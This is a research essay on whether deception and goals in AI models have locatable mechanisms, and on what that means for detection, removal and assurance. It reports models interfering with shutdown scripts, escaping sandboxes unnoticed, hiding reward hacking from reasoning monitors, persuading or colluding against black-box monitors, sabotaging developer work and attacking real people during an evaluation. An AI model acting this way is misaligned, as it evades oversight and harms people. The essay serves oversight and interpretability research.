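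The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions map the network's plan. They improved when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, as expected if it was using the time to plan.

They then designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the probe's direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used directions from untrained probes.

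| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player takes the long route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box takes the long route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The network therefore uses the plan that the probes read. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that in a network of the same design, the plan can be read without probes. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as "path channels". A typical path channel is active at a square if a box will later move from there in a particular direction, such as right.

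To test the labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute their activity from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The plan is easy to read but spread across much of the network, since path channels make up about three fifths of all channels. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 37 non-path channels.

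They also worked out much of the planning method from the network's weights. Some weights start path segments at the boxes and targets, and others extend these segments one square at a time in both directions. When a path reaches an obstacle, negative values spread back along the path and erase it. If two paths compete, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. Multiplying the extending weights by 1.4 let the network solve a level 40 squares wide, although it had trained only on boards ten squares wide. Four other networks, trained separately, had the same main parts.

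Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. This supports part of Wentworth's second assumption, because ordinary training did produce a search. But the search is not general-purpose, since the network's channels represent moves on a Sokoban board and its weights start paths at boxes and targets. Wentworth's critics would expect this, although playing a single game does not require a more general search.

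The network's preference for short routes, which training encouraged by penalizing every step, shows how a goal can lack a location. Paths grow at a limited speed, so a short one usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses its rivals. The network does not store path lengths and compare them. The researchers used this timing effect to make the network choose the longer of two paths. Because the preference comes from the timing of the whole process, no channel contains it in a form that a developer could rewrite.

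Changing a plan also does not change the goal behind it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that when researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed and followed a better one.

### Anthropic's hidden-objective audit

Nobody has described a language model's goals in this much detail. Researchers have instead trained goals into language models and asked others to find them. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported one such contest, in which four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective. The objective was to exploit reward models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used the same objective to test their written descriptions of activations.

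*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original researchers trained a goal into a model. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as favoring responses that recommend films. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases and for hiding that it did so. If the model also exploited the few biases left out of this second stage, it had probably learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

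Of the four teams, the three that could examine the model's weights and training data identified the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. One such prompt had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and 1.2% of samples revealed information about the biases. Another asked it to continue a third-person description of the assistant, and 11.4% of samples revealed such information.

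Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent succeeded 13% of the time by itself and 42% when the system combined the findings of many agents. Success depended on interpretability tools and searches of the training data. But finding a document about reward models in the training data only shows what the model learned and doesn't show where the network stores that knowledge.

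The replication by Sheshadri and colleagues gives better evidence about location. They trained Llama-3.3-70B in a similar way, and after they trained it against confessing, the unusual prompts revealed almost nothing. They examined the 20 features of a sparse autoencoder that were most active at the start of the model's replies. One feature was active both when the model processed the documents about the biases and when it recommended a film, gave a country's population unprompted or used needless decimal places. They infer that these behaviours share a mechanism.

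The feature is a good candidate for a signal shared by many seemingly unrelated behaviours. However, in the original Llama model it responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so it is not specific to the objective. To find out whether the behaviours depend on it, researchers would have to suppress it and check whether all the biases weakened together, including those left out of the second stage of training.

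Interpretability tools did less well on a wider range of models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 behaviours into Llama-3.3-70B, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, using four methods for each behaviour to make 56 models. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access named the behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. Tools that generated many varied prompts raised that rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

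Tools that read or changed activations helped only with some models. When the models had learned a behaviour from documents describing it, and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger kind of training, the tools made the investigator slightly worse. Steering towards honesty reduced the investigator's overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then confessed to faults they did not have. These results do not show that the behaviours lacked a location, because the investigator sometimes had the right evidence but misread it. For example, it found a feature for programming-contest formats but did not work out that the model cheated on programming tests.

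### A switch for a persona

In the audits, researchers trained the model to have an objective they had chosen. Training can also produce behavior it did not target, as Jan Betley and colleagues found in a study released in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. For example, it gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. This effect, called emergent misalignment, did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about the character of an assistant that would secretly harm its users.

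Researchers at OpenAI, led by Miles Wang, used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause and found several features associated with misaligned personas. The one they called the "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly and could also be used to predict whether a model would show it. Training on a few hundred harmless examples made the model well-behaved again.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues calculated a direction for misalignment from one misaligned model in Alibaba's Qwen family. Removing that direction also reduced misbehaviour in Qwen models trained on different harmful data. But when they confined the training to nine very small additions to the network, six contributed to misalignment in general, while two contributed only to misalignment in the subject of the training data.

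A direction like this turns a trait on or off, but finding it doesn't show where the mechanisms that the trait uses are. A model needs much the same knowledge to give malicious advice as to give good advice, so that knowledge is probably still there when the trait is off. Researchers could check by suppressing the persona feature and asking the model to explain how a fraud works. If it explains the fraud as well as before, the suppression has changed the model's tendencies but not its abilities. Restoring good behaviour takes only a small amount of training, which also suggests that the harmful training mostly selected a character the model could already play.

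A persona is not a goal in Wentworth's sense either. A model with a toxic persona can give harmful answers on many subjects without searching for ways to reach any particular outcome. Turning the persona off could remove a motive for deception, but it would not give researchers a place to insert a new target.

### Goals that nobody trained in

Goals that researchers train into a model may be unusually easy to find. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Julian Minder and colleagues that narrow training leaves unrealistically clear traces. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher probability even in unrelated text. Kocher and colleagues compare each token's logit before and after training and list the tokens that rise most often. In tests on models with implanted biases, the list pointed to about a third of the biases without any targeted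 questions. An earlier method based on activations did worse when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, so a goal acquired during varied training might leave a much fainter trace.

Audits may also measure how readily a model mentions its flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied medical models with an implanted bias about race or gender. An auditor without internal access found the bias more often in models that mentioned it more often, with a correlation of 0.79. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending only on how the researchers had trained the same 14 behaviours.

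Trained-in goals can nevertheless spread beyond their training examples. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work. Two versions that had practised sabotage only on coding tasks also gave worse answers to questions about Anthropic, but their answers to unrelated questions were mostly unaffected. This pattern looks more like one of shard theory's context-dependent influences than a single goal governing everything the model does. But the training data included normal behaviour on other tasks, so the researchers may have taught the models to make this distinction.

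The maze network's tendency to go to the top right corner is a better example of an unintended goal, because it arose in ordinary training. Mini and colleagues calculated one direction for the cheese and another for the corner. Subtracting the cheese direction made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding the corner direction made the network more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to go there. The researchers could therefore strengthen the unintended goal and weaken the intended one, which is the opposite of what a developer would want.

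## What each answer implies for oversight

People who oversee AI models want to detect deception when it happens, remove it from a model, and have good reason to believe that the model will not deceive in untested situations (assurance). How much they can achieve depends on whether deception has a compact mechanism, leaves a distributed signal that a probe can read, or leaves no signal that stays the same across kinds of lie and versions of a model.

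| | Compact mechanism | Distributed but readable signal | No stable signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Watch a few components | Probe many neurons, perhaps in several layers | Use a separate probe for each known kind of lie, plus outside checks |
| Removal | Delete or rewrite the components | Suppress a direction, with an uncertain effect on the lies | No known target |
| Assurance | Strong for any lie that needs the mechanism | Statistical, for kinds of lie like those in the tests | Only from limits on what the model can do |
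| Likely first failure | Another route to deception | New kinds of lie, and false alarms | A lie that leaves no evidence in text or actions |

### If deception has a compact mechanism

If one small circuit were necessary for all of a model's lies, a monitor would only have to watch that circuit. Developers could also delete it and check that the lies stopped. They could then claim that the model would not lie even in situations they had never tested, because it could not lie without the circuit. Tests of behaviour alone cannot support that claim.

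Deleting a deception circuit might not stop all of a model's deception. The model might have a backup circuit that matters only once the main one is gone, or it might arrive at deceptive plans through general problem-solving, as in Soares's story. Further training could also rebuild the deleted circuit. If the next version of the model ran the same algorithm on different components, developers would have to find the circuit again.

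An edit can also seem to remove something that is still there. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, gave an example in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025. If a model's early layers work like a database, an edit could make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome either by deleting the record for Paris or by adding ten records for Rome that outweigh it. Some edited models, if told "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born, answer "Rome", which suggests that the edit added records and left the old one in place. Nanda thinks much of what researchers call unlearning is suppression. Someone with the weights can undo suppression more easily than they can recreate lost knowledge, so it matters whether an edit to a deception circuit removed it or only suppressed it.

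### If a search finds no mechanism

How much researchers learn from a failed search depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a compact mechanism exists, and that their search would find it 30% of the time if it did. After the search fails, the probability that the mechanism exists is

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 41%

This probability is only a little lower than before. If the search could find such mechanisms 95% of the time, finding none would reduce the probability to 5%.

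Nobody knows how often a search would find a deception mechanism that exists in a model. Researchers can estimate this by planting mechanisms in models and searching for them, but planted mechanisms may be unusually easy to find, so the estimate would probably be too high. A failed search is therefore only weak evidence that no mechanism exists, and it is not evidence that the model has a readable distributed signal.

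A detector that finds no deception may have missed it. Wiblin suggested to Nanda that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%, and that a new model might deceive in a way that leaves a different trace. Nanda does not think that interpretability, or any other safety research, can make people confident that a model is not deceptive, but he still considers it very useful to find deceptive models fairly reliably.

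### If the signal is distributed but readable

A distributed signal can still be detected, as the 4,096-neuron example and the FIBS detectors showed. Removing deception is harder, because the direction that a probe reads might only accompany the lie rather than cause it. In that case, if developers suppressed the direction, the model would go on lying and the probe could no longer detect it.

Even a good detector would mostly raise false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose a detector catches 94% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 3% of honest ones, which is close to the axial probe's performance on the Bird Labs denials. For every million transcripts, the results would be:

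| Transcripts that are deceptive | Deceptive transcripts flagged | Honest transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94 | 29,997 | 0.3%, or about 1 in 320 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 940 | 29,970 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,400 | 29,700 | 24% |

If 1 transcript in 10,000 is deceptive, the detector can wrongly flag only about 1 honest transcript in 10,600 for half its flags to be right. To show with 95% confidence that it was this accurate, researchers would need to run it on about 32,000 honest transcripts without a false alarm.

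The detector would still help reviewers decide which transcripts to read. They would have to read only 3% of them and would miss only 6% of the deceptive ones. A second detector with the same accuracy could narrow the search further. If the two made independent errors, about 1 in 11 transcripts flagged by both would be deceptive, even at the lowest rate in the table. But if both responded to something like role-play, they would share many false alarms, and the second would add little.

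Developers can also look at a model's overall rate of flags. An honest model would receive about 300 flags in 10,000 transcripts, while a model that lied in 1% of them would receive about 391. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 17, so the difference would stand out even though most individual flags were wrong. This works only if developers know the false-alarm rate precisely, because an honest model that did more role-play than the test data contained could also receive 391 flags.

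### If no signal is stable

If each kind of lie left a different trace inside the model, and every round of training changed those traces, a probe could detect only the kinds of lies it was trained on, and only in that version of the model. Developers would have to monitor the model's text and actions and limit what it could do. A common way to monitor a model is to have a second language model read its output.

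*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) describes three models that the Deception Team at FAR.AI built to show how such a black-box monitor can fail. The first accurately monitors dangerous responses, except that it always approves its own answers about developing bioweapons, which it recognizes without a label. The second hard-codes the expected answer to a programming problem's only test case, then adds an argument that persuades a weaker monitor to accept this, even though the researchers have warned the monitor about the trick. The third always uses the word "incidentally" when it answers physics questions and denies doing so unless someone gives a password.

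These demonstrations do not show how often ordinary training produces such failures, but they do show that a black-box monitor has to be both capable and trustworthy. A linear probe avoids part of this problem because it cannot be persuaded and has no reason to collude. FAR.AI's team concedes that black-box monitors may handle new situations better because they can draw on a language model's broad knowledge.

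### Behavioural tests when models suspect a test

Simple behavioural experiments can sometimes explain a model's actions without internal measurements. Nanda's colleagues studied models that interfered with a shutdown script while working on maths problems. The models' written reasoning suggested they thought a shutdown would stop them from finishing the task. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, the interference stopped completely.

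Such tests are less convincing if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site Ifeng. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, and the runs are typical of real use, the true rate of bad behaviour is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of those runs, and in the worst case always behaves well when it does, only 40 runs are informative and the limit rises to about 7%.

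A model can consider that it may be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models' behavior changes by having an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its audits. The internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a critic writing as cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic could try to find out by suppressing the awareness signal and rerunning the tests, although this might also change other things about the model.

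Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model suspects it is being tested, and it deserves much more weight than good behaviour under the same suspicion. During one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

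### Written reasoning that leaves things out

Many current monitors read a model's written reasoning, which is easier to interpret than its activations. These monitors depend on the model needing to write down its reasoning and not leaving out the incriminating parts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

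Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the institute's figures reported by 凤凰网. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The report has no figures on how often they leave content out without being told to.

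A similar trend affects monitors that read only actions. The institute asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. Even so, it refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

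Training can also make written reasoning less revealing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on the written reasoning itself. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

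If those features track the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted admissions would have shown a decrease in hacking. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the decline in mentions. Training a model against an internal detector can likewise degrade the detector's signal.

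### What researchers and laboratories expect

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model in terms of its neurons and circuits. He hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

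In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that Amodei's MRI analogy supports their own approach, which starts from patterns across many neurons. An MRI scan shows which brain areas are associated with a task, but it cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron. They report that researchers have already used such patterns to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. If deception leaves a distributed signal, their approach is the better place to start. But the analogy is also discouraging, because MRI detected lies poorly.

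Nanda initially hoped that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models. By July 2025 he thought that this would probably not happen in time, and that interpretability should be one of several imperfect safeguards. According to Wiblin's summary, he moved from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". This position depends least on whether deception is localized or distributed. However, it assumes that the safeguards fail for different reasons, and a model that recognizes tests and can leave things out of its reasoning weakens both testing and reasoning monitoring at once.

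OpenAI's recent statements make internal methods look more necessary. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a "core pillar" of the company's safety cases, the arguments a developer makes that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI has relied partly on reading its models' reasoning, but it now expects that to become harder as models improve, because better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. Monitors could read activations instead, but developers would first need evidence that this detects lies that training produced, since several detectors did badly on them.

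### Building a location in

Developers could also try to choose in advance where a model learns something. Training normally calculates a small change to every weight for each example. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) describes a method that blocks some of these changes, so that chosen examples update only a designated part of the network. Deleting that part afterwards should remove what the model learned from those examples.

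In one experiment, researchers routed 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting these neurons worsened the model's predictions of both ordinary text and text about hazardous biology. The researchers repaired some of the damage by briefly training the model on ordinary text, then tried to restore the lost knowledge by training it on two biology examples. Its average error remained 0.182 above its original level on the biology text, but only 0.032 above it on ordinary text. The difference persisted when the researchers excluded the 20 routed words, so the deleted neurons had held more than those words.

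Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the designated neurons have learned from labelled examples, they also help predict related unlabelled examples, so the rest of the network has less error to correct and learns less about the topic. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one entry of the residual stream, and that entry also became associated with "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

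Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that treats three kinds of training text differently. They used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia:

| Training text | Weights that the model uses | Weights that training changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the designated weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
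| Labelled as another subject | All but the designated weights | All but the designated weights |

For the same loss of other knowledge, the method removed more biology knowledge than leaving the biology articles out of the training data did. It slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. Restoring the lost biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. The amount of retraining needed is better evidence of real removal than a low score immediately after deletion.

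In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to a behavior, reward hacking, rather than to knowledge of biology. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model a puzzle that required combining numbers to reach a target. The model also had to return the code that checked its answer, so it could cheat by changing the check. The monitor recognized only one way of cheating, which was to replace the check with one that accepts any answer.

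The researchers added two sets of new neurons to the model. When the monitor flagged an attempt, training changed only one set, which they later deleted. Otherwise, training changed both.

| Method | Attempts in which the model cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | About 26%, by a method the monitor missed |
| Extra neurons deleted, but no routing | About 22% |
| Routing, before deletion | Up to 38% |
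| Routing, after deletion | Almost none |

A developer who used the penalty and trusted the monitor would have thought the cheating had stopped. After routing and deletion, the model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's on a version of the puzzles where it could not cheat.

In this experiment, the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never became common during routing, perhaps because the model already earned full reward from the kind the monitor recognized. The experiment therefore does not show that the deleted neurons had absorbed them. Experiments with a much smaller model are more informative. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" to its answers, and the monitor missed the word "indeed". In some of these experiments, the model used undetected tricks throughout training, and deleting the neurons suppressed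 those tricks too.

Models trained with routing often do worse at the intended task than models trained with penalties, because they may learn useful skills in the neurons that developers later delete. If a model cheats on every attempt, it never practises the intended behaviour. Cloud and colleagues also found their results sensitive to which examples they routed and where.

None of these experiments routed deception, which would be much harder to label than biology because the words alone do not show whether a statement is a lie. Even for biology, Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that found 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. To label deception, developers would need a lie detector, and the lies it missed would be the ones they most wanted to remove. Absorption could help with those lies only if they shared a mechanism with the lies the detector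 caught. Routing human-written text about deception would not solve the problem, because the model could lose its ability to recognize fraud and still learn to lie if training rewarded lying.

If developers managed to route deception, they could monitor the designated part instead of deleting it. Cloud and colleagues suggest treating strong activity in such a part as a sign that the model is using the corresponding ability. Developers might also be able to move an ability after training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes this for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many feed-forward blocks, called experts, for each token. Hazardous text trains only a few removable experts, while general text trains the original experts with the removable ones switched off. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts should then fade.

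Weight-sparse training makes a model's mechanisms easier to find, and researchers don't have to choose in advance where to put them. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had few connections. On simple coding tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same mark that opened it, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, which makes the method impractical for the most capable systems. Researchers would not need to label lies before training such a model, but they would still need labelled lies afterwards to find the circuits that produce them.
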